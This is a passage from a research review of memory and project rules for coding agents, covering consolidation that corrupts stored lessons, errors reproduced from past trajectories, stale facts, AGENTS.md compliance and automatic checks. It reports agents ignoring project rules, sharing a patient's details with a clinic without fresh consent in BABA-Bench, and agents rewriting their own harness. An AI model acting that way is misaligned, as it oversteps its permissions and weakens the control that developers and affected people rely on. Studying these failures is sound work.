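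Leaving out these two groups shows more clearly how much the agent needed memory in the other traps. Of the 162 follow-up runs remaining in each condition, it passed 3 (2%) without memory, 82 (51%) with verbatim memory, 72 (44%) with the hybrid and 94 (58%) with Mem0.

Singh doesn't treat the two groups as valid tests of whether a system can reject bad memories, because an agent with no memory passes them automatically. There are also only six such traps. Still, verbatim memory turned 18 passes into 18 failures. MemDev-Bench found the same kind of harm in tasks designed to provoke it.

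### Singh's RepeatedErrorRate

Unlike the other studies in this section, DreamBench-SWE includes a measure of repeated mistakes:

$$\text{RepeatedErrorRate} = \frac{\text{repeated errors}}{\text{opportunities to avoid repeating an error}}$$

An error counts as repeated if the same labelled error occurred before the current session and appears again in the agent's new patch. The denominator excludes sessions with no earlier error to repeat. This measure is close to the recurrence rate defined at the start, but it only detects mistakes that end up in the patch. It would miss an agent rewriting eleven files and then restoring them.

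The rate was 14.2% for the hybrid and 22.5% for verbatim memory. The hybrid may therefore be better at preventing repeats, even though the two systems' pass rates did not differ significantly. But this comparison doesn't show how much either system reduced repeats compared with no memory. Singh treats the measure as a diagnostic and bases the main conclusions on passed tests.

Singh also reports a pooled rate of 57.1% (1,512 repeats in 2,646 opportunities) and notes that it includes systems with little or no memory. This rate may describe how Singh built or scored the traps more than what the agents did. The main experiment ran each trap 63 times, three times on each of 21 systems. The denominator is exactly 42 times 63, which makes sense if 42 of the 60 traps offer an opportunity. But the numerator is exactly 24 times 63, which would happen if 24 traps counted as repeats in every run and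 the other 18 in none, whatever memory the agent had. The pooled counts for using outdated facts and for applying feedback too widely are also exact multiples of 63.

### Could the agent have found out anyway?

The benchmarks differ greatly in how much an agent can find out for itself. In DreamBench-SWE, the private marker exists only in the record of an earlier session. An agent without that record almost always fails, so memory can help a lot. In MemDev-Bench, the agent can read the repository, run the tests and study the bug, and it solved 73% of the tasks without memory. Many of the remaining tasks may be hard for reasons that have nothing to do with missing facts.

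Continual Learning Bench shows a similar pattern within one study. The best system learned most clearly in two tasks where an agent without memory can't recover missing information. In the sales task, the agent sees one shop's figures for the past year, and older data is no longer available. In the other, it has to map radio transmitters that are often silent and therefore missing from the current scan. Experience made little difference in the software task, where almost everything useful is in the repository.

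The database task falls between these. An agent can always rediscover how the tables are organised, but each exploratory query lowers its score. Claude Code achieved 43.6% of the possible gain there, compared with 65.1% on the sales task.

However, memory doesn't always help when an agent lacks information, because the agent must first extract the right lesson from its experience. In the poker task, the agent plays against opponents with fixed habits and can learn little about them from a single hand. In another task, it has to combine evidence from several medical studies. The best system gained almost nothing from memory in either task, though memory should help in both. In the medical task, the systems seem to have drawn the wrong conclusions from misleading correlations.

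Memory is most likely to raise a coding agent's success rate when it supplies information from outside the repository, such as a developer's preferences, the reason for rejecting an earlier design, or the behaviour of an outside service. File locations and build commands are less likely to help, because a capable agent can usually find them.

But success rates leave out much of what a developer would want from memory. As with retries, an agent can complete a later task even if it repeats an old mistake. A study of task success could find no benefit from the build lesson, even if the lesson prevented the mistake every time. In MemDev-Bench, runs with full trajectories were shorter, which suggests that experience can reduce unnecessary work, but a shorter run doesn't show whether the agent avoided a mistake it had made before.

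This also affects which lessons a system should store. Claude Code's automatic notes skip whatever the agent could derive from the code. That sensibly keeps the notes short and probably loses few solved tasks. But in Dosu's 59 sessions, agents repeatedly had to work out the same build step, even though the repository's instructions listed the command. If an agent doesn't usually look up a fact before acting on a wrong guess, the fact is worth storing to prevent repeated mistakes, even when it is already in the repository.

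## How a memory store creates and preserves mistakes

The formula for the chain from writing a lesson to applying it assumes that applying a lesson makes a mistake less likely, but a wrong lesson makes it more likely. Suppose the made-up values from that example stay the same, except that the stored lesson raises the chance of the mistake from 50% to 90%. The mistake then recurs 63% of the time, and it would recur 90% of the time if every step in the chain worked perfectly.

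A memory store can end up with wrong lessons even if every lesson was correct at first. Rewriting can distort a lesson, and the facts behind it can change. A deleted lesson can also return, because the records of sessions in which the agent followed it are still there.

### Correct solutions, worse memory

Many memory systems consolidate by having a model rewrite many trajectories or lessons into fewer, more general ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tests this on coloured-grid puzzles. The model receives examples of a grid before and after a change and writes a Python function that applies the rule behind it. Each rule combines one of six ways to select objects, such as "the largest", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring.

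The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it build a memory from correct solutions to those same puzzles. When it consolidated all the solutions in one update, it went on to solve 18 of the 19. When it updated its memory after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10, or 53%. (The paper's abstract says that it failed on 54%, but the figure and appendix agree on 10 of 19.)

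The result was less dramatic when the experiment was repeated ten times. One-pass consolidation no longer preserved everything, and GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% after it, compared with 55.8% after repeated updates. The 14-point gap is still well outside the variation between runs.

The 100% starting point is also probably too high, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved. A wider set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer baseline. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of them at least once in ten runs, but an average run solved only 58.5%. With consolidated memory, the average was 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The 20-point drop from the no-memory average is a better estimate of how much consolidated memory hurt performance.

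Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points, so a long context doesn't explain the accuracy lost with the damaged memory. An automatic search for a better prompt recovered part of that loss, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt it found tells the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint.

The researchers also ran a coding agent, OpenCode, with four newer models and let it manage its own memory. The table shows how many of 50 puzzles it solved with each model.

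| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 (after 32 updates) | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 (after 64) | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 (after 64) | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 (after 128) | 9 |

Each best score is the highest of several measurements, so chance probably accounts for some of the later decline. Memory never helped GPT-5.5 solve more than one extra puzzle, and by the end it solved five fewer than at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 ended up solving four more than at the start, so its memory was still useful, though less than before.

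### What rewriting does to a lesson

Some of the damage came from grouping puzzles that didn't belong together. In one run, ten passes through the 19 puzzles left a single entry in memory, a recipe for treating the largest object as a frame, deleting the frame and everything outside it, and hollowing out the rest. GPT-5.4 was then given a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. It followed the frame recipe and failed all ten tests, but without memory it passed all ten. When the model could choose what to keep, it collected examples of all six types only after seeing 568 examples, whereas forced consolidation made it generalise after every eight.

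Rewriting also removed the conditions for applying a lesson. In a test on ALFWorld's household tasks, a small model, GPT-5-nano, updated a good initial memory 200 times. Afterward, 21 of the 38 entries included an instruction to light up target objects with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. A useful entry about cooling objects had disappeared. An agent using this memory completed 22 tasks, compared with 41 using the initial memory and 19 without memory. A stronger model might have rewritten the entries more carefully.

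Counting how often a lesson has proved useful doesn't protect the lesson if the count carries over when it is rewritten. ExpeL keeps a vote count for each rule, and in one run the top rule had 99 votes. Many of those votes dated from when the rule gave specific advice about examining an object with a lamp. After many edits, the rule told the agent to prioritise actions that advance its current subgoal, which doesn't help it choose what to do next.

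When all the examples came from one type of puzzle, the memory had the opposite problem and fitted them too closely. The model still solved exact repeats but did badly on simple variations.

The build lesson could go wrong in the same ways. Suppose Monday's entry reads, "If the shared package's compiled files are missing, build it before running the tests." In another session, a missing-module error came from a mistyped import, so the instruction in a second entry is to check the import path. A model that groups entries by error message might merge them into "When tests report a missing module, correct the imports and rebuild." The merged entry no longer includes a way to distinguish the two cases.

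A further rewrite might produce "Make sure dependencies are ready", which is true, but a search for the missing-module error might not return it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, warns that consolidation can drop the names and identifiers that a later search needs.

The puzzle researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update to find out which part of the process causes the damage. The model scored 38.6% without memory.

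| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite entries freely | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions, with no consolidation | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but the table doesn't clearly support that. Forbidding rewrites and deletions gained only 7 points. Hiding the earlier entries from the model as well gained another 20, which suggests that old mistakes were shaping new entries. But hiding them seemed to hurt when the model processed eight puzzles per update. The model also couldn't spot duplicates, so the store grew until it no longer fit in the context.

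The model's weights never changed and it kept receiving the same puzzles, so this isn't the forgetting that training can cause.

### Errors that outlive their rule

Deleting a bad entry may not be enough to remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop that they call error reproduction:

1. An agent retrieves a faulty rule and follows it.
2. The harness saves the trajectory, including the actions that the rule led to.
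3. A model later reads the trajectory and infers a lesson from it.
4. The new lesson contains the old error, and the store accepts it.

In the running example, suppose an agent retrieves the merged entry about correcting imports and rebuilding. It changes the imports in eleven files to a different path that also works, then runs the build. The tests pass because of the build, and the harness records a success. The developer then deletes the bad entry. On Friday, a background process reads the week's successful sessions and writes, "Fix missing-module errors by correcting the imports," because the trajectory contains the import changes as well as the build. Learning only from successful sessions wouldn't have prevented this, since the session was recorded as a success.

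Let $q$ be the chance that a model writing a lesson reads records influenced by a faulty one. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that it then writes a faulty lesson, and $\eta$ the chance that the store accepts it. The probability of the whole sequence is

$$P(\text{faulty lesson returns}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Deleting the original rule stops agents from retrieving it, but $q$ stays above zero as long as the affected trajectories are available. Reviewing new lessons lowers $\eta$, and excluding the affected trajectories lowers $q$.

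There is good evidence that a model can turn its own errors into instructions. In one of the puzzle experiments, GPT-5.4 updated its memory from both successful and failed attempts. Two of the final five entries described a rule that no puzzle used, about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes. The researchers had expected the failures to help the model remove bad entries, but they traced this rule to a line of code that kept appearing in failed programs. No stored rule had caused those failures, so this case shows only the second half of the loop, in which errors become stored rules.

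The evidence for the full loop is weaker. Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied AIDE) flagged a stored lesson as harmful if tasks that used it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons derived from records exposed to a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points.

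That pattern could also arise without any inherited error, because lessons from hard tasks will tend to look harmful even if they are correct. A lesson also needed only three retrievals to qualify for a label, and the paper doesn't report how many lessons were in each group. Wang and colleagues don't claim the results show cause and effect. A stronger test would be to plant a faulty rule, let agents follow it for a while, delete it, and then compare how often it appears in those runs and in runs that never contained it.

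### Keeping the records and discarding the guidance

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores past trajectories and their outcomes, but no lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the harness retrieves up to five similar trajectories. It can show them to the agent directly or have a model turn them into patterns to imitate, an overall strategy, or a list of mistakes to avoid. The harness discards this guidance when the task ends.

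A selector learns which of the four options works best. Once it has enough experience with similar tasks, it usually picks the option $\mu$ with the highest value of

$$\hat r_\mu + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of similar past attempts, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used option $\mu$, and $\hat r_\mu$ is that option's average reward, with more weight on closer and more recent matches. The reward includes a small penalty for the extra call to a model. The second term, scaled by the constant $c$, favours options that the selector has rarely tried.

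The store never accepts a lesson, so $\eta$ is zero. An error can still pass from one trajectory to the next, because temporary guidance affects what the agent does and the harness saves the result.

Wang and colleagues tested three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The agents built their memories over ten rounds of 50 tasks, then attempted separate test tasks with the memory frozen. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations of model and benchmark:

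| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Anti-Persistence | 59.9% |
| Stored trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Reflexion | 52.9% |
| Stored trajectories and lessons | 49.3% |
| Stored lessons only | 49.0% |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two, both with the Gemma 4 model, Reflexion did slightly better on ALFWorld (98.0% against 97.3%), and storing both trajectories and lessons did better on ScienceWorld (56.3% against 54.1%). Neither difference is large compared with the variation between runs.

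Another experiment isolates the effect of discarding guidance by comparing Anti-Persistence with a version that stores it for later tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing guidance lowered success every time, and by much more for Llama 4 Scout, the weaker model. This supports discarding guidance but doesn't show that reproduced errors caused the drop. Stored guidance could also have misled agents directly, or taken up context that a better example could have used. The experiments measure task success, not how often agents repeated a known mistake.

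Reviewing lessons before storing them gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 filtered new lessons on WebShop, an agent with a lessons-only memory improved from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Discarding all guidance also discards reliable lessons, which can help. Wang and colleagues also tested prewritten lessons on 30 tasks from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. The agent succeeded on 23% of tasks without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones, so in this small test correct lessons helped much more than wrong ones hurt.

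### Facts that stop being true

A lesson can also become wrong without its text changing. For example, Monday's original entry about building the shared package becomes misleading once the package is renamed, as in Thursday's failure.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated an agent that chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks. Partway through, the tool that used to work stops working. During the 40 tasks after this reversal, success depended heavily on how the memory handled the old information:

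| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps everything (append-only) | 21.0% |
| Replaces an entry only after a new success | 21.0% |
| None | 30.9% |
| Clears its entries after detecting failures | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

Replacing old entries didn't help here because the agent kept choosing the old tool, so it never had a new success to store.

TEPA gives each memory a key for its subject and a value for what it asserts, such as "tool for this file type" and the name of the tool. It counts how many later observations support the value ($s$) and how many contradict it ($f$), and estimates the chance that it is still valid as

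$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA withdraws a memory if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the memory's recent success rate falls below 34% after at least three outcomes. The check on recent results is important because, under the first rule alone, a memory with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradictions before TEPA withdrew it. Withdrawn memories go into an archive and can return if they become correct again.

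The agent in this simulation is a fixed program, so the 21% shows what happens when an agent trusts outdated information, but not how often a language model would trust it. A coding agent might notice that the error persists and look for another cause, although some agents in MemDev-Bench continued to follow a memory despite evidence against it.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated changing user preferences. After the preferences reversed, the agent succeeded 13.8% of the time with append-only memory and 83.7% with no memory. TEPA with an extra validation step avoided this drop, but did no better than no memory over the whole test.

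When a real language model answered questions about updated facts, TEPA raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.0%, but keeping only the newest value for each key did equally well. TEPA scored lower than append-only memory on questions that required combining facts (4% versus 8%) and with a very long history (0% versus 35%). TEPA withdraws outdated entries, but this doesn't help if the system then fails to find the current ones.

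These tests also supply the keys in a standard form. In the tool simulation, corrupting 20% of the keys lowered TEPA's success from 95.0% to 77.7%. Some coding facts have an obvious key, such as "test command for the web application". "Build the package before changing imports" is harder to key, because no new observation directly contradicts it after the package is renamed. Copilot's approach of linking each entry to particular lines of code may work better. If the entry cites the line with the package's name, a change to that line shows that the entry needs checking.

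### Why raw records aren't enough

*Useful Memories Become Faulty* itself points out that raw histories grow without limit and are hard to apply to new situations. This is the main objection to keeping every trajectory and never generalising, an approach these results might suggest.

The comparisons also give only limited support for keeping raw records. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 91% of tasks when it received logs of earlier runs, compared with 57% to 75% for three systems that write general lessons. Results were mixed on AppWorld, which is closer to coding. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 66% with all the logs and 74% with lessons from ACE, the system that keeps a playbook. The AppWorld logs were also prose summaries of individual runs rather than raw records. Summarising a run is therefore not necessarily harmful, but merging many runs and rewriting the result may be riskier.

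An archive can grow without making the prompt longer. Anti-Persistence retrieves about five trajectories however many it has stored. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld, five worked better than one or ten. But each agent had only 500 training runs to search. Finding the right five would probably be harder after a year of sessions, especially when the useful part is one build command in the middle of a session about a form. Recording that command in a short lesson can make it easier to find.

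Raw records can also mislead a model, which may imitate the mistakes in them. New guidance written from a record can repeat an earlier misreading of it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a review of memory compaction, describes an agent that loses a good memory and "reconstructs a bad one on demand".

So a long-lived project probably needs some abstraction, and one way to make it safer is to consolidate less often. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0% on the puzzles when it consolidated 32 solutions at a time, compared with 43.2% when it consolidated after each one.

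Checking each update also reduces errors. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trains a model to write updates that include the new information, preserve existing information and add nothing unsupported. Compared with the best alternative for each type of error, this reduced omissions by 40%, corrupted entries by 79% and invented content by 50%. The remaining errors could still build up over hundreds of updates.

Repeated consolidation can preserve useful knowledge, as intended. In one illustrative ALFWorld run from *Use and Disuse* (2026), a lesson about using a desk lamp gained support from several kinds of object and became more general, while details of individual episodes faded.

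Each lesson should keep a link to the sessions it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A model judge attributed 52% of the failures to a memory that the agent followed, and in 20% the memory was wrong. In one example, the run that produced a wrong rule contradicted it, so an agent that checked that run could have rejected the rule.

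In the running example, an agent could open the session that produced "correct the imports" and see that the tests passed only after the build. The harness should also record which lessons each session used. A developer who deletes a bad lesson could then find the sessions that used it, the code they changed and any new lessons they produced.

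## Written project rules and automatic checks

A team can also put a lesson into the project itself, either in a context file such as AGENTS.md, which the harness loads every time it starts, or as code that flags or blocks the mistake. In the made-up chain from writing a lesson to applying it, guaranteeing that the agent receives the lesson lowers recurrence only from 37% to 31%, because the agent still has to act on the text. If a check guaranteed that step too, recurrence would fall to 18%.

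### Context files and task success

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help agents complete tasks. They ran Claude Code, Codex with two models, and Qwen Code on 300 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite. They also built 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written context files. Each agent tried each task once without a context file and once with a model-generated one. On the new tasks, each agent made a third attempt with the developers' file.

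| Tasks | Context file | Change in tasks solved, points | p-value | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| New tasks | Generated | −2.0 | 0.37 | +23% |
| New tasks | Developers' own | +2.4 | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The cost rose because agents with a context file ran more tests and searched and read more files. Most context files included an overview of the codebase, but agents with an overview didn't reach the relevant files any sooner.

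*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026), a smaller experiment, varied how the agent received the text. Khatri ran Claude Code and Codex on real changes from three Python repositories, three times per task and condition, for 288 scored runs.

| Context | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
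| Files by topic, read when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

By Khatri's own calculation, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 points, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. Its analysis of near-misses is more informative. Khatri found none that a missing fact about the repository would explain. In one, the task required the agent to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure.

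One written warning did seem to make an agent repeat a mistake less often, though it didn't eliminate the mistake. The context file for the opshin compiler includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with it in the prompt, and 1.67 times when it could look the text up. This is close to a measurement of recurrence, because the file warns about the specific mistake being counted. But the result comes from only four tasks, one of which showed the opposite pattern, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact.

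### Good compliance in experiments, broken rules in practice

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents generally follow context files, mainly because agents used tools more often when the file named them. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap probably exists because files tend to mention uv in projects that already use it, but agents also used the tools named in a file more when they had the file than when they tried the same tasks without it.

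Agents may follow an instruction file even when it is outdated. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated file in about 90% of choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code rather than the file from 4.2% to 91.4%. This problem could affect a team that renames its shared package and forgets to update AGENTS.md.

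Yet broken instructions were the most common breakdown in developers' logs. This is partly because of how the cases were selected, since the count includes only breakdowns that developers complained about. Tang and colleagues' rates for command-line sessions imply roughly one complaint about a broken instruction every 40 turns, which is compatible with agents following most of their instructions.

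Whether agents follow a rule also depends on what it requires. An agent installing a package has to use some tool, so a rule that names the tool adds no work. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested rules that open-source projects set for AI contributors. Agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI or verifying the work. When a rule required them to refuse the task or hand it over, none of the four agents ever complied.

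Agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so at first the problem was mostly that they hadn't seen the rules. Quoting the rule in the prompt raised disclosure to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5, but refusal stayed at 0% for three agents and reached 10% for GPT-5.5. Refusal rules are an extreme case, because following them means not doing what the user has just asked for. But a rule like "don't change the imports" is somewhat similar when changing them looks like the fastest way to make the tests pass.

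Sessions in the experiments are also simpler than many real ones. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agent one issue and one prompt, whereas a developer may add instructions over dozens of turns. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance tended to fall as an agent wrote more code within a session. File length, from 25 to 500 lines, made no detectable difference to compliance, which doesn't support Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines. However, the study tested a deliberately trivial instruction, and compliance with harder ones may depend more on file length.

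### Compliance in real commits

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked agents' commits against the context file in force at the time, rather than relying on complaints. They had a model turn individual instructions into scripts that inspect a commit, then ran each script on commits that touched the relevant type of file. This produced compliance rates for 2,053 instructions.

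The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but few instructions had rates near it. For 54.4% of the instructions, agents complied in every commit checked, and for 37.3% they complied in none. If this pattern is real, agents are likely to break a rule again once they have broken it, even though the harness keeps loading it.

Some of the split is an artefact of small samples. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and a quarter had only one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% were still at 0% or 100%, but faulty scripts would also produce these extremes. A researcher read 94 of the scripts and found that only 71% implemented the instruction correctly. The most common error was treating an example from the context file, such as a filename, as a requirement, which could make every commit fail. Other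 scripts count a commit as compliant whenever they find nothing to inspect, so every commit could pass.

### Reading a rule and breaking it

Compliance studies based on commits can't show whether the agent considered the rule. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark outside coding, comes closer to showing this. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney tested 14 models as patient advocates, who help people obtain care by dealing with clinics, insurers and suppliers. Each model worked through 47 simulated cases three times and could open general guides, including one that explains when to get a patient's consent.

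Agents opened the consent guide in 76% of runs. They still acted without the necessary permission in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs where they hadn't opened it. The guide may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose whether to read it. At best, it prevented about a quarter of the failures.

In one case, Claude Opus 5 asked a patient for permission to contact his primary care office, and he agreed. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and member number, and cited the earlier consent. The agent treated consent as required but overlooked that the rule applied again to a new organisation.

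The same permission failures also recurred across runs that shared no memory. Of the 658 combinations of model and case, 256 had a permission failure in at least one of three runs, and 68% of those 256 had one in at least two. If every combination had been equally prone to them, the 68% would have been only about 16%. Like invented package names, these mistakes are concentrated in particular situations.

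Coding agents may apply rules more reliably, since they get error messages and work in a more familiar setting. But much as in the consent case, an agent can follow the rule "validate user input" in the input form it was asked to write but not in the import script it adds an hour later.

### Turning a lesson into a check

With an automatic check, the agent no longer has to recognise that a rule applies. For example, a regression test runs the program and fails if an old bug returns. A lint rule examines source code without running it and flags a forbidden pattern. A command check runs before the agent executes a command and can block it.

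For Monday's mistake in the running example, a command check fits best. A team could build it in these steps:

1. **Describe the mistake.** The agent runs the application's tests while the shared package is unbuilt.
2. **Find the earliest observable sign.** Here, the compiled files are missing when the agent issues the test command.
3. **Write the condition and the response.** If the files are missing, the harness stops the command and returns "Build the shared package first", with the exact build command.
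4. **Try it on known cases.** It should stop a run in a fresh copy, allow one after a build, and do nothing in a repository without the package.
5. **Turn it on and record each time it fires.**

Automated systems follow much the same procedure. *TellOnce*, by Zhou and colleagues, turns a user's correction into a check, which is a program where possible and otherwise a question for a model. Before activating the check, the system generates three to nine test cases, including some where the rule doesn't apply. If no reliable check passes, the correction remains written guidance. Ordinary style rules may not need a custom check. *Still Manual?* (2026) describes a method that breaks a written standard into separate rules, finds the matching settings in an existing linter and fills in their options.

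The condition in step 3 is also useful for measurement. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) compiled 823 mandatory repository rules into checks, each with a precondition that determines whether the rule applies. If it doesn't, the result is "inapplicable" rather than a pass. The precondition therefore counts opportunities to repeat a mistake, and the rest of the check counts actual repeats. Dividing repeats by opportunities gives a recurrence rate. If the precondition is too narrow, it will hide violations.

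When a check runs determines what it can prevent. A lint rule that runs before a commit keeps a bad import out of the codebase, but the agent has already written the import by then. This is still a recurrence, although it does little harm. A team that counts only mistakes in finished code would see an improvement, even if the agent might still be making the same mistake at first in every session.

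### Enforced rules on GitHub issues

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, compared written rules with enforced ones. The system reads an AGENTS.md file and rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. "Use pytest" under a heading about the backend becomes a rule about backend tests only. A coding agent then generates the appropriate check:

- For rules about commands, a small program takes the place of a tool such as npm and inspects each command before passing it on.
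- For rules about code, a query searches the parsed source for forbidden patterns.
- For rules about structure, a program maps which modules import which others and looks for forbidden links.
- For rules that require judgement, a model reviews the change and can issue a warning but not block it.

Sharma generated AGENTS.md files for 12 repositories from their existing documentation and settings, and produced 788 checks. The agent, OpenCode with GPT-5.2, attempted 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks under each condition. When given feedback, it had up to five rounds to correct its work.

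| Condition | Final patches with no violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| AGENTS.md and a model's review | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| AGENTS.md and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures are biased in favour of the checks, because the same checks supplied both the feedback and the final score. An agent could satisfy a faulty check without following the rule. When people reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code, about one in six wasn't real.

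The gain in solved tasks doesn't have this problem, because the benchmark's own tests determine which tasks count as solved. The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and extra rounds alone don't explain it, since the model's reviews allowed just as many rounds. But the experiment didn't measure repeated mistakes, and it enforced rules that projects already had, not lessons from an agent's failures.

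ContextCov is designed to apply ambiguous rules strictly, even though this causes false alarms. For example, "use pnpm" also blocks npm, yarn and bun throughout the repository. Sharma argues that developers can correct a bad block, whereas a missed violation may go unnoticed. This is reasonable for a choice of package manager, but wrongly blocking the only working fix could stop an agent altogether.

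### Mistakes that a check can catch

A mistake needs an observable sign, and a program has to be able to distinguish it from similar but correct behaviour.

| Mistake | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Running tests before building a package | Look for the compiled files before the test command runs |
| Bringing back a bug that someone fixed | Regression test |
| Using a forbidden function or import | Lint rule or import map |
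| Changing another component's private data | Warning from a model |
| Solving the wrong problem, or choosing a poor design | Usually none, beyond guidance and review |

Many project rules can't be tested with simple checks. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from context files. Their model labelled 44% as explicit, concrete and verifiable from the changed files, but the share was 28% in a sample whose labels a person corrected. They obtained a script for 63% of the instructions the model had labelled verifiable, though the manual review suggests that many of those scripts were wrong.

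Some of the excluded rules can still be enforced elsewhere. Following "run the linter" leaves no trace in a commit, but the harness can record whether the agent ran the linter, and can also run it itself. Rules such as "keep the design simple" remain difficult because two competent developers might disagree about whether a change complies.

The build mistake also shows why it matters which sign a check looks for. A check that blocks import changes whenever a module is missing would have stopped the agent on Monday and Tuesday, but it would also have blocked the correct fix on Thursday, when the package had a new name. Checking for the compiled files avoids this, because they existed on Thursday.

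Even where a check is possible, someone has to write it, and a rare mistake that wastes two minutes may not justify the work. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) notes that teams encode far fewer rules than they would like, and provides 113 real checks for testing whether models can write them from a description.

### PROJECTMEM's warning before an edit

PROJECTMEM, the failure log introduced earlier, takes a position between written advice and an enforced check. The function that the agent is supposed to call before an edit searches the log and the version history for that file, without using a model, and returns any of the following:

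- failed attempts on the file in the past 30 days
- four or more commits to it in that time
- a recent reversal of a change that affected it
- the latest recorded decision about it
- issues in the file that are still open
- notes about it that may be out of date

Three or more failed attempts raise the severity from "warn" to "block", but the standard version only reports and never stops a commit.

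Malo and Qiu illustrate this with a fictional payment service with a bug in the code that receives messages from a payment company. The agent first tries a five-second lock, which makes the bug rarer but doesn't remove it. It then tries to filter out duplicates by message number, which fails because the numbers repeat. A third approach works. When a later session is about to edit the same file, the function returns the two failed approaches and why they failed.

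This delivers the warning when the agent is about to act, which a search at the start of a session can't do. In the formula's terms, it improves retrieval. The agent still has to call the function and heed the result. The function also doesn't check the proposed change, so it returns the same warning whether the agent is about to repeat a failed approach or try a new one.

PROJECTMEM would fit Monday's mistake poorly because it looks up lessons by file, and this lesson is about a command. Suppose the log records the failed import rewrite against one of the eleven files. If the agent starts another feature on Tuesday by editing a different file, the agent gets no warning.

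Malo and Qiu evaluated whether the tool is practical. On a synthetic repository with 1,500 log entries, a check took about 79 milliseconds, down from 42 seconds in the previous version, which is fast enough for an agent to run one before every edit. They didn't record how often warnings appeared, whether the warnings were relevant or whether they changed anything. They propose an experiment that would plant known failed approaches in a project and count how often agents repeat them with and without the warnings.

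### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Agents can also write such checks for themselves. In harness self-revision, an agent attempts a set of tasks, then a model reads the records of those attempts and changes the prompts, tools and control code for the next round. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) tested two published revision methods, AHE and Meta-Harness, when the type of task then changes. They used the same model throughout.

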